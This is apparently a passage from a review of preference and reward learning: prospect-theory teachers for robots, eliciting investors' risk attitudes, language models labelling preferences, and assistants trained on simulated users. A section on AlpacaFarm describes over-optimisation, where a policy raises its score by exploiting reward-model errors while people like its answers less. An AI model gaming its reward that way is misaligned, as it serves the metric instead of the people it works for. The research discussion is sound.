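Overweighting the rare loss matters more here than loss aversion. If the standard chooser used the true probabilities, the gamble would be worth 6.2 and beat the sure gain. With the distorted weights but no loss aversion or curvature, the gamble would be worth only 3.7, less than the sure gain of 5.

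When there are many possible outcomes, the weights depend on their rank. The worst loss gets $w(p)$, and each milder loss gets the amount by which $w$ rises when its probability is added to the combined probability of the worse losses. With fifty equally likely losses, the standard chooser gives the worst one a weight of 7.7% and the second worst only 2.9%. If all fifty got 7.7%, the weights would add up to 385%.

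### A robot among pedestrians

Tung and colleagues, at the University of Colorado Boulder, simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot could go forward, slow down, stop, turn left or right, or go forward to either side. Pedestrians don't always react the same way, so the researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene and treated the 50 results as equally likely.

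Each run produces five measurements, and the true reward is their weighted sum. Progress towards the goal has a weight of 0.30, distance from the nearest pedestrian 0.10 and a smooth path 0.05. Making pedestrians change course has a weight of −0.20 and collisions −0.25.

Three simulated teachers label pairs of actions. One uses expected utility, and the other two use the standard and strong versions of prospect theory. All three have the same reward weights, so they differ only in how they handle uncertainty. Each samples its labels using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, as B-Pref's noisy teacher does.

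Two learners then fit a reward to the labels. The expected-utility learner estimates only the five reward weights, while the prospect-theory learner estimates the weights and the teacher's risk parameters together. Tung and colleagues grade each learned model by its action regret in scenes kept out of training. Action regret is how much less the model's choice is worth to the teacher than the action the teacher values most.

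For each teacher, the learner that assumed that kind of teacher did best. With the expected-utility teacher, the expected-utility learner had the lowest regret. With both prospect-theory teachers, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more labels, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. The results are averages over five runs.

In the first result, the prospect-theory learner did worse because it had to estimate more parameters from the same labels. Expected utility is a special case of prospect theory, with all five risk parameters equal to 1, so the prospect-theory learner could in principle have matched the expected-utility teacher exactly, and its disadvantage should shrink as labels accumulate. More labels would not help the expected-utility learner in the same way, because it cannot represent distorted probabilities.

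Fifty runs is a small sample for studying rare events. A collision with a true probability of 1% is missing from about 60% of such samples, and if it appears once, the teacher treats its probability as 2%. The experiment can still compare the learners, since the teachers judge the sampled outcomes, but it provides little evidence about how either learner performs when accidents are much rarer.

### When fear of risk looks like a difference in values

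Suppose the owner of a delivery robot chooses like the standard prospect-theory teacher, and the loss of 100 in the earlier gamble is a damaged parcel. The owner takes the sure 5 points over the gamble. An expected-utility learner can fit this choice only by changing the value of an outcome. If the other values stay fixed, the loss from damage must exceed 490 points, because 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 490 = 5. The learned reward then makes a damaged parcel almost five times as bad as the owner thinks it is.

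The mistake does no harm as long as the chance of damage stays at 1%, because the robot makes the same choice its owner would have made. But suppose the robot can take either a shortcut with a 50% chance of damaging the parcel or a detour that always loses 60 points. The owner values the shortcut at −59.6 and the detour at −82.6, so they prefer the shortcut. The learned reward is −245 for the shortcut and −60 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

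The same problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour instead of from their labels. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most such methods assume the person is indifferent to risk. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, adds that a learned reward can also reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a commuter who avoids a fast road may dislike it or wrongly believe it is closed.

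Including risk attitudes in the model does not fully solve the problem. In the original gamble, a chooser with $\lambda$ = 2.25 who stands to lose 100 points makes the same choices as one with $\lambda$ = 1 who stands to lose 251. The first is averse to losses in general, while the second considers this particular loss worse. Because $\lambda$ applies to every loss, their choices differ only when other losses are involved. Lazzati and Metelli similarly show that choices only partly determine a person's utilities, and that observing the person in several environments helps.

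Action regret can't distinguish these two explanations if they lead to the same actions. A more direct check would compare the learned reward weights with the true ones, which Tung and colleagues know because they chose them. The distinction matters to a designer who regards overweighting as a mistake and wants to combine the person's values with accurate probabilities, because the learned values must then be right. A robot that only achieves low action regret has learned to act as if rare collisions were more likely than they are.

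The experiment also omits an intermediate model, an expected-utility learner with a curved utility function. Such a curve can represent some caution, and Lazzati and Metelli's method uses one, but Tung and colleagues' expected-utility learner adds up points without it. Some of the prospect-theory learner's advantage might therefore disappear against a more flexible expected-utility learner.

### Finding a risk attitude by asking questions

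Tung and colleagues' learners must use whatever pairs they receive. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each question to reveal as much as possible about an investor's attitude to risk. Their method searches a list of candidate attitudes for the one that best explains the answers.

Each candidate reduces a range of possible losses to one number, and the investor is assumed to prefer the portfolio with the lower number. Two common examples are value at risk, which at the 90% level is the loss a portfolio exceeds only 10% of the time, and expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Others measure the gap between good and bad outcomes. All of them weight outcomes by rank, much as prospect theory does, but none has a separate term for loss aversion.

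One of Liu and colleagues' sample questions distinguishes between the two common risk measures, value at risk and expected shortfall. In the worst 10% of cases, portfolio A loses between 9 and 13 units, and portfolio B loses between 9.5 and 10. An investor who uses value at risk picks A, since 9 is less than 9.5. If losses are spread evenly within those ranges, expected shortfall is 11 for A and 9.75 for B, so an investor who uses that measure picks B.

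The method repeats four steps:

1. It takes the two candidates that currently look most probable. In 1% of rounds, it takes two at random instead.
2. It asks the question that best separates them.
3. It multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by 0.55, and that of every other candidate by 0.45.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Because 0.55 and 0.45 are close, one careless answer can't rule out the right candidate, but learning is slow. If an investor answers according to their true attitude 90% of the time, each question that separates two candidates adds an average of 0.16 to the log odds in favour of the right one. At 60%, it adds only 0.04, so the less consistent investor needs about four times as many questions.

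Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated investors, using 19 candidate attitudes and questions based on the past returns of 100 large US companies. The method identified the right attitude quickly when answers were 90% consistent, and after roughly 100 questions when they were 60% consistent. For comparison, if 100 questions all distinguished between the same two attitudes, answers that were 60% consistent would still favor the wrong one about 2% of the time.

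They also prove that the method eventually settles on the right candidate if it is on the list and the investor favours the right answer to every question. But with the experiment's settings, the guarantee doesn't apply until after about 200 billion questions, even for an investor who is 90% consistent. The simulations are better evidence that 100 questions may be enough.

An earlier questioning method, which Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, also assumes that the true attitude is among the candidates. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when it is not. In each case they report, the method settled on a similar candidate:

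| True attitude | Candidate chosen |
|---|---|
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | Average loss in the worst 10% |
| Gap between the 40th and 60th percentiles of loss | Gap between the 30th and 70th |
| Average loss between the 60th and 90th percentiles | Average loss between the 70th and 90th |

This is only partly reassuring, because the estimated probability of the wrong candidate rose to nearly 100%. That probability measures how well a candidate does against the others on the list, so it can be high even when all of them are wrong. Liu and colleagues could see the error because they had chosen the true attitude themselves, but an adviser could not see it with a real client, whose true attitude is unknown.

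The first error in the table would probably give the client a bolder trading agent than they wanted. Liu and colleagues trained agents to trade the S&P 500 index under different risk measures. The agent that minimised the average loss in the worst 5% of cases bought in fewer situations and bet against the index in more than the agent that used the worst 10%. Liu and colleagues tested the questioning and the trading separately, so they did not measure how the error would affect a client's portfolio.

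### Scoring an adviser's suggestions

Wang and Wong (2026) developed *PreFER*, a design for an automated investment adviser that presents one recommendation at a time. The client sees the investment's possible gains and losses, scores it and indicates whether it is too cautious or too bold. The design is meant to spare clients from stating their risk aversion as a number or comparing a long menu of portfolios.

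The adviser assumes that the client's utility from wealth $x$ is

$$U(x) = -e^{-\gamma x},$$

where $\gamma$ now stands for risk aversion. Under this formula, the best amount to invest is inversely proportional to $\gamma$. In Wang and Wong's example market, a share gains 15% with a probability of 70% and otherwise loses 10%. A client with $\gamma$ = 3 should invest 1.67 units of money in it, one with $\gamma$ = 5 should invest 1.00, and one with $\gamma$ = 7 should invest 0.72.

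*PreFER* treats the score as the probability that the client would accept the recommendation. A second formula calculates that probability from the adviser's guess and the client's true $\gamma$. The score is 100% when the two match and falls as they move apart. A score below 100% fits at most two values of $\gamma$, one on each side of the guess, and the client's answer of "too cautious" or "too bold" shows which is right. A single exact score is therefore enough to identify $\gamma$.

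Scores from people would not be exact, so Wang and Wong add random errors to the value of $\gamma$ that each response implies. They compare an adviser that uses only the latest response with one that averages all the responses so far. In their simulations, each response had a 40% chance of coming during a shock, such as a health problem, which made larger errors possible. These are the scores from one of two simulated clients:

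| Interaction | Latest response only | Average of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| 7 | 96.9% | 97.7% |
| 8 | 58.7% | 99.3% |
| 9 | 67.1% | 99.7% |

Averaging is steadier but not always faster. If this client accepted any recommendation that scored at least 92%, the adviser that used only the latest response would finish after three interactions and the one that averaged would finish after five. With the second simulated client, the averaging adviser would finish first, after four interactions instead of six.

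Averaging works because the simulated errors have a mean of zero, so it would not help with a client who is anxious throughout the session and keeps calling reasonable investments too bold. The scoring formula could also introduce bias. Some people never give full marks, and if a client rated a perfect recommendation 90%, the estimate of their risk aversion would be wrong. Wang and Wong suggest that advisers could use sliders or coarse ratings, but they have not checked with real clients whether the formula converts such ratings into the right value of $\gamma$.

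A single $\gamma$ may also be too simple. With any positive value, the client always prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. But Tversky and Kahneman's participants mostly avoided risk only when a gain was likely; when a loss was likely, 87% of their choices favoured the gamble. An adviser that estimated $\gamma$ from questions about gains would wrongly predict how these people treat losses.

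### What recovering the parameters proves

All three methods rely on a form of parameter recovery, in which researchers generate choices from known parameters and check whether their method can recover those parameters. Psychologists usually start by fitting a model to real participants' answers. They then simulate new answers from the fitted parameters, fit the model again and compare the two sets of parameters, as *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* describes. The simulated choosers here are built without the first step, though Tung and colleagues took the parameters for one of their teachers from an earlier study of people.

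If a method can't find the loss aversion of a simulated chooser who follows prospect theory exactly, it is unlikely to find a person's. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes one such failure, in a test by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, where loss aversion was hard to recover because its effect was easily confused with that of the exponent for losses. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* calls loss aversion the least reliable parameter in prospect theory.

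If the choices came from the assumed model, a successful recovery shows that the questions contain enough information and that the estimation works and tolerates some noise. Suppose a program picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, with occasional mistakes. A learner that assumes alphabetical choice would recover the rule and the error rate very accurately, but this would not be evidence that people choose investments alphabetically.

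Tung and colleagues' design is more informative than a simple recovery test because it also pairs each learner with teachers that do not choose the way it assumes. This shows how much worse a learner does when its assumption is wrong. But each simulated teacher fits the assumption of one of the two learners, and a real person may fit neither.

### Checking the model against people

Prospect theory has much better support than alphabetical choice because it was designed to fit experimental results. The evidence for its standard parameters is narrower. They are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, whose cash valuations of the same gamble on different days had an average correlation of only 0.55. A teacher with these parameters behaves like a composite of the students but is far more consistent than any of them.

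Tung and colleagues also put the students' weighting constants into a different curve from the one Tversky and Kahneman fitted. Under the original curve, the 1% chance of loss in the worked gamble has a weight of 4.0% instead of 5.7%, and the gamble is worth 1.8 instead of −0.2. A simulated chooser would take the sure 5 points under either curve, but if the sure gain were only 1 point, it would take the gamble only under the original curve. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them, and say their curve fits well between 5% and 95%. Rare collisions can easily fall outside that range.

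Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested prospect theory by asking 30 people online whether they would stop at a yellow light or try to get through and risk a $500 fine. Most said they would stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and stopping was the worse choice on average. Prospect theory matched the answers better than a noisy expected-reward model in that case, but no better when the chance was 95%.

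In a second task, people stacked cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but fell 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people asked online preferred the stable tower, and the ten who built towers in the laboratory chose it in 75% of trials. A robot that used prospect theory to predict their choices got in their way less, and they finished sooner.

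The design of these comparisons somewhat favours prospect theory. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to people's choices and measured how closely each reproduced them. With two options, the noisy expected-reward model cannot predict that a majority will pick the worse one, so it could not match these results. The faster teamwork is stronger evidence that the predictions were useful.

The tower task also shows that a simulated chooser's preferences depend on whose parameters it has. With Tversky and Kahneman's standard parameters, the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, because the chooser overweights the 20% chance of success. It would therefore have preferred the tower that most people avoided. Kwon and colleagues' model predicted the choices correctly because they had fitted its parameters to people doing the task.

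The difference may be because these people learned the odds by watching videos or building towers. Kopsacheilis (2017), in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, explains that people act as if they overweight rare events when they read the probabilities, but underweight them when they learn the probabilities from experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports an average gap of 13.3 percentage points between choices based on description and choices based on experience when the probability is 5% or less.

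Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Researchers running such a test would have to decide how to present the 50 outcomes of each action. A labeller who reads that 2% of runs end in a collision may behave like one of the prospect-theory teachers. A labeller who watches the runs one after another may give the single collision too little weight, and neither prospect-theory teacher models that behaviour.

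## Language models that label preferences in place of people

A language model can compare two emails, two summaries or two descriptions of a robot's movements, whereas a prospect-theory teacher can only choose between outcomes that someone has already turned into numbers. A developer can change the language model's criteria by rewriting its instructions.

### From a prompt to a label

The developer writes a prompt containing the task, the two options, the criteria for judging them and the format of the answer. Many prompts also ask the model to reason before it answers. In *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for training robots, the model first analyses how well each attempt achieves the goal, then picks one or declares the pair undecided, and finally checks its decision and adds a confidence score from 0 to 1.

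Language models often favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Developers usually address this by asking again with the order reversed. If both answers pick the same option, they keep the label. Otherwise, they can discard the pair or call it a tie.

The simplest label is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the other. A developer who can see the model's next-word probabilities can also preserve its uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words. A's share of the two is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If the same option's share is 0.55 when the two are shown in reverse order, the average is 0.65, so the loss for the reward model uses $\mu_1$ = 0.65 and $\mu_2$ = 0.35. Without access to the probabilities, the developer can ask the model many times and use the share of answers that favor each option, or have the model score each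 option separately and compare the scores.

A label of 0.65 measures how strongly the labeling model favors one word, not the chance that a person would prefer A. If 90% of people would prefer A, a reward model trained on 0.65 will learn too small a gap between the two options.

### From constitutions to rule-based rewards

Anthropic introduced AI feedback in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, and a language model used them to choose the less harmful of two answers. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The following year, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google used an off-the-shelf language model to label pairs of summaries. They found that reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as the method became known, could perform about as well as learning from human feedback, according to *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*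 (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024).

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, split the judgement into narrower questions. When a chatbot should refuse a request, the questions might be whether its reply contains a short apology and whether it lectures the user. A language model estimates the answer to each question, and training adds a weighted sum of the estimates to the ordinary reward model's score. Developers can check each judgement separately and change a rule without collecting new human comparisons, but the rules still describe what the developers want.

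### AlpacaFarm's deliberately unreliable annotators

Anthropic used AI feedback to train a better model. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated labels that would lead researchers to the same conclusions about training methods as human labels, including how training fails.

AlpacaFarm created 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model, the prompt's format and examples, and the number of pairs judged at once. For training, it also flipped 25% of the labels at random. The simulated labels cost between $6 and $12 per 1,000, compared with $300 for labels from crowdworkers.

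Before the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the expected agreement to about 58% (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 57.5%).

A labeller can reach 65% agreement with people without understanding much of the answers. Hauptvogel and colleagues tested simple text rules on two sets of human choices between chatbot answers. Always choosing the longer answer matched people about 70% of the time on one set but only 52% on the other. The best rule on the second set, choosing the answer with fewer offensive words, reached 60% but applied to just 1.3% of pairs. A labeller with a strong preference for length could therefore appear to match human choices fairly well or little better than chance, depending on the dataset.

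Dubois and colleagues also screened their crowdworkers, keeping the 16 of 34 who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, and training on either kind of label made the models' answers longer.

#### Reproducing over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, a policy's score keeps rising mostly because the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and people start to like its answers less.

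Dubois and colleagues saw this pattern with human labels and with their noisy simulated labels, but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. A researcher who used only that prompt would have wrongly concluded that much longer training was safe. They would also have overrated best-of-1024, which generates 1,024 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The likely reason is inconsistent labelling. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy simulation and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. Over-optimisation was strongest when the simulation combined the 13 annotators with random flips, but it also seemed to appear with the flips alone.

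Random flips do not change which answer the simulated annotators favour on average, but they limit how large the majority for that answer can be. If every annotator prefers A, 75% of the labels are still for A after the flips, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points, in the Bradley–Terry model. With only 10,000 labelled pairs, the reward model can also fit some of the noise.

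#### Training a model for people to use

Dubois and colleagues also ran the strict version of the downstream test, with one model trained on human labels. People compared each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Source of preference labels | Share of answers people preferred to Davinci003's |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
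| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The labels that best reproduced human inconsistency did not improve the model, while the more consistent GPT-4 labels provided about half the benefit of human ones. "About half" is a rough estimate because, with 805 test questions, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The results are still good evidence that a labeller can be useful for studying training methods but not for training a product, or the other way round.

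The simulation's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking based on human labels and human evaluation. Some of these were existing models, such as GPT-4, for which only the evaluation was simulated. Without them, the correlation was 0.94 across six models. Two of the six had learned only from example answers, so the comparison covered just four methods of learning from preferences. Both rankings put those four in the same order.

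### Judging robots from text and pictures

The language models in AlpacaFarm judged text, which is what they were built to process. A robot's movements first need a description. Tu, Sun and colleagues, in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, describe a method called RL-SaLLM-F that trains a simulated robot arm without using the task's built-in reward:

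1. A program takes two ten-step segments of the robot's past behaviour and writes out the positions of the gripper, the object and the target as text.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, reads the task and picks the better segment. It then judges the pair again in reverse order, and the program discards the pair if the two answers conflict.
3. The model writes an imaginary segment that starts in the same place but achieves the goal better. The program adds it to the data as preferred to the original.
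4. The reward model learns from both kinds of pair, and the policy trains on its scores.

The third step deals with a problem at the start of training, when both segments usually show aimless movement. One gripper may drift up and the other to the left, with neither getting closer to the button it should press. Without the second and third steps, GPT-4o-mini's labels on the button task matched those of a scripted teacher 58% of the time. Checking both orders raised this to 65%, and adding the imaginary segments raised it to 72%. The imaginary segments improved the labels indirectly, by improving the policy, which then produced pairs that were easier to compare.

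Across eight tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained by the scripted teacher, though they learned more slowly on some. On the button task, they matched an agent trained directly on the true reward. This is surprising because 28% of the labels differed from the script's. PEBBLE, the algorithm RL-SaLLM-F is based on, usually failed on a button task when Cheng and colleagues flipped 30% of a script's labels.

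Many of the language model's disagreements may be on pairs that are nearly tied, which would do less harm than labels flipped at random. The imaginary segments also matter, since success rates were notably poor without them. When the model writes out the path to the button, it provides something closer to a demonstration than a judgement. RL-SaLLM-F is therefore weaker evidence for the quality of language models' labels than its success rates suggest.

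#### Two judges and edited attempts

Wang and colleagues' PRIMT gives the labelling model more information. Before training starts, a language model writes programs that produce 200 varied attempts at the task. Some fail, but the attempts are still more useful to compare than random movement. During training, one model reads the recorded positions and actions as text, which shows the timing of a movement more clearly, while another looks at 10 to 20 still images from each attempt, which show where things ended up.

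Each model judges every pair several times, with the order shuffled, and takes a majority vote. Its confidence is then

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average confidence of the winning votes}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of votes that agree}).$$

If four of five votes choose A with an average confidence of 0.9, the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. Weighted rules then combine the two models' answers. If they agree and at least one is confident, their answer becomes the label. If they disagree, the rules favour a confident image judge when the attempts look very different, and a confident text judge when one movement is much jerkier than the other. If neither is confident, the pair gets no label.

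When one attempt is clearly better, a language model makes a slightly worse copy of it, for example by adding a hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. The reward model learns to score the original higher than the copy at the edited steps and about the same elsewhere. An ordinary label applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't show which steps made the difference.

On all eight simulated tasks, PRIMT did better than methods that used only text or only images. It came close to the scripted teacher on most and beat it on two. On a harder task with two robot arms, its final success rate was 64%, compared with 78% for the scripted teacher and 33% for a labeller that used only images. A real robot arm trained in simulation with PRIMT lifted a block in seven of ten attempts and stacked one in six of ten. With an earlier language-model method, it lifted the block four times and stacked it twice.

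#### The missing human labels

Neither study collected preference labels from people. Wang and colleagues report that PRIMT performs nearly as well as human feedback at less than a tenth of the cost, but the performance they attribute to human feedback comes from the scripted teacher. They estimate that 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000, at 5 to 10 cents each, while PRIMT cost about $80 to $124 per task. Labels from AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers cost 30 cents each, so the saving could be larger than Wang and colleagues estimate.

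The performance comparison is a bigger problem. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, a crowd and a script often disagreed about the same clips, so a labeller that disagrees with the script might match people's preferences better or worse than the script does. Tu and colleagues suggest that some of their model's apparent errors arise because the script picks a winner between nearly equal segments.

The prompts also contain very little about what a person might want. The description of one of Wang and colleagues' tasks is "to press a button on a surface". The results are good evidence that language models can recognise progress towards a simple stated goal, which is useful where nobody has written a reward, but they don't show that the models would notice a movement that people find clumsy or alarming.

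### Judging on behalf of a particular person

A language model can also receive a description of one person and judge on their behalf. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well this works.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started with questions that real users had asked about the arts, lifestyle and society, and a list of what each user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met these criteria and another that avoided them. Human annotators and a language model acting as judge then scored both answers against the criteria. The two sets of scores favoured the same answer in 97.5% of the 2,830 pairs and opposite answers in nine.

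Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, started with facts about users inferred from their real conversations with chatbots, such as that someone is a Java developer. Three annotators chose the facts that were relevant to a new request. Language models then wrote a personalised answer and a generic one, and the annotators rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, which was better for someone to whom each fact applied. The ratings of five language-model judges correlated with the annotators' average at between 0.11 and 0.38. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3.

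#### Why both results can be true

The judges in the two studies had different tasks. Suppose a judge knows that someone asking for a dinner recipe wants it to be vegetarian and take under 20 minutes. Ma and colleagues' pairs resemble an easy choice between a quick bean curry and a slow beef stew. Zhang and colleagues' pairs resemble two bean curries, one of which begins "Since you're a busy vegetarian", and it is much harder to say whether that opening makes it better.

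Ma and colleagues also removed unclear cases. Annotators checked the answers, and a model rewrote any with problems until every answer passed. The preferred answers then averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria, and the others about 1.5. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic ones, so the differences were often small or favoured the generic answers.

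Noise in the human ratings explains part of the low correlation. The three annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If their errors were independent, a judge that perfectly captured what they had in common would have a correlation with their average of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.325}{1 + 2 \times 0.325}} \approx 0.77.$$

By the same reasoning, a fourth annotator would reach about 0.44. The best language-model judges reached 0.36 to 0.38, not far below another person but well below what a good predictor of the shared opinion could achieve.

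The five models also made errors that the annotators did not. All of them gave personalised answers higher average ratings than people did, and several rewarded answers merely for mentioning a fact about the user. The models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant to a request, while people marked only about 20%. The models agreed with one another more than people did, so a vote among several models would not have removed this bias.

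#### Knowing what the person wants

In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash chose the intended answer in 98% to 99% of pairs when it had the right personal criteria, and in 72% to 76% when it didn't. The lower figures were still the best results without the criteria in each of the three subject areas. The model could do better than chance without them because some of the criteria, such as wanting practical advice, are shared by most people.

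General-purpose reward models became less accurate on average when they were given a user's past questions. They did better when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. The hard part is therefore inferring what a user wants from their past questions, which a judge that already has the list does not have to do.

Reward models that were more accurate on these pairs did not reliably produce better chatbots either. Ma and colleagues trained a small language model with each of six reward models, then used a language model to grade the results against the users' criteria. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best chatbot, and the correlation between the reward models' accuracy ranking and the chatbots' quality ranking was only 0.37.

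In both studies, annotators used information about the users to judge for them, and nobody asked the users themselves. Ma and colleagues' 97.5% figure shows that a model and a human reader apply the same list in the same way, but the user might have cared more about one item than another, or about something not on the list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

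### Personas and the annotators they describe

If nobody knows a person's criteria, a developer may give the model a demographic description of that person and hope that its opinions match theirs. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) tested this on labels for abuse and hate speech. These labels apply to single messages rather than pairs, but the study still addresses whether a model can stand in for a particular annotator.

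Eight people had labelled messages in a collection of conversations with chatbots as abusive or not. Sarumi and colleagues wrote eight personas based on what was known about these annotators and had Llama 2 13B, a language model from 2023, label the messages in the role of each persona. They compared each persona's labels with those of every annotator.

Seven of the eight annotators were most similar to Olivia, the persona of a white British woman, and the eighth to the persona of another white British woman. The other six personas matched no annotator. The model had apparently learned something about how the group labelled messages, but the persona descriptions did not reproduce the differences between annotators.

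A second dataset contained tweets about Brexit, labelled by three Muslim or immigrant annotators and three with a Western background. The labels from the persona of a male Muslim migrant most resembled those of two annotators from the Western group. The personas' labels also matched one another far more than the people's did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.35 for the people and between 0.58 and 0.81 for the individual personas, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's answers.

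A newer model might separate the personas better, and a more detailed description would give it more information. But some of the difficulty comes from the method. Two people of the same age, sex and nationality can disagree about whether a joke is abusive, and a description that fits both doesn't specify which of them the model should imitate.

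## Training assistants on simulated users: a controlled comparison

Unlike a labelling model, a simulated user determines which situations an assistant encounters in training. Suh and colleagues, at Berkeley, measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained several assistants, each with a different simulated user, and kept the starting model, judges, scoring guide and learning algorithm the same. Then they asked people to talk to the trained assistants.

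### Four simulated users

All four simulators started from the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each received the user's goal for a conversation, such as converting a website into a PDF. Another model had written these goals by summarising conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

- The basic role-player follows a prompt to act as a human user with that goal. The prompt tells it to make little effort, hold back details at first and make occasional mistakes. It writes every message, including the first.
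- The second role-player has the same prompt, but its first message comes from the real conversation.
- The third also starts with a real message, and receives a persona drawn at random for each conversation. It might be impatient, type carelessly or ask side questions that the assistant can't answer.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned from the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. Training adjusted it to predict what the person wrote next and when they left. It too starts with a real first message.

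Only the last of these has learned from the way people continue a conversation once an assistant has replied.

### The loop and its reward

The assistant in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator and the assistant talk until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach five exchanges. Real WildChat conversations are that short 91% of the time.
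2. Two judge models read the whole conversation and the user's goal. Each gives a score from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant met the goal, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. The average of the two scores is the reward.
3. The program runs five conversations from the same starting point and compares their rewards. If they score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the average is 7, so training makes the assistant's replies in the last two more probable and those in the first two less probable.

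The third step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares conversations only within a group, so all five have to use the same persona. Otherwise, a conversation with the impatient user would look worse than one with an easy user, even if the assistant's replies were just as good. A full run took about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight graphics processors.

### What 283 people preferred

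The 283 participants, recruited online, each chose a piece of writing to work on, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult. At every turn, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation then continued from that reply, for at least five turns in total. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices per pair. A tie counted as half a win.

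| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

"Untrained" here means the assistant before any practice with simulated users. Three days of practice with the basic role-player produced no improvement that people could detect. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of context, though some found it too long or too literary. They found the assistant trained with the basic role-player thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

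This is the cheaper form of the downstream test because it leaves out a third assistant trained on live conversations with people. Two other features of the design affect how to interpret the 58%. All the tasks were writing tasks, where the fine-tuned simulator turned out to help most. Both assistants also replied to one shared conversation, so neither could steer it alone. An early clarifying question from one assistant might have helped three turns later, but by then both would have benefited from the answer.

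The human study also compared the fine-tuned simulator with only the weakest role-player, and the two differ in both their first messages and their follow-ups. Suh and colleagues used an automated test to separate the effects of these two differences.

### Personas, size and type of task

WildBench contains 1,024 real WildChat conversations, none of them used in training. The assistant writes the last reply in each, and judges check it against about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. Suh and colleagues took a majority vote of three judge models, all different from the two that had supplied the reward.

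| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real first messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| The same, with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

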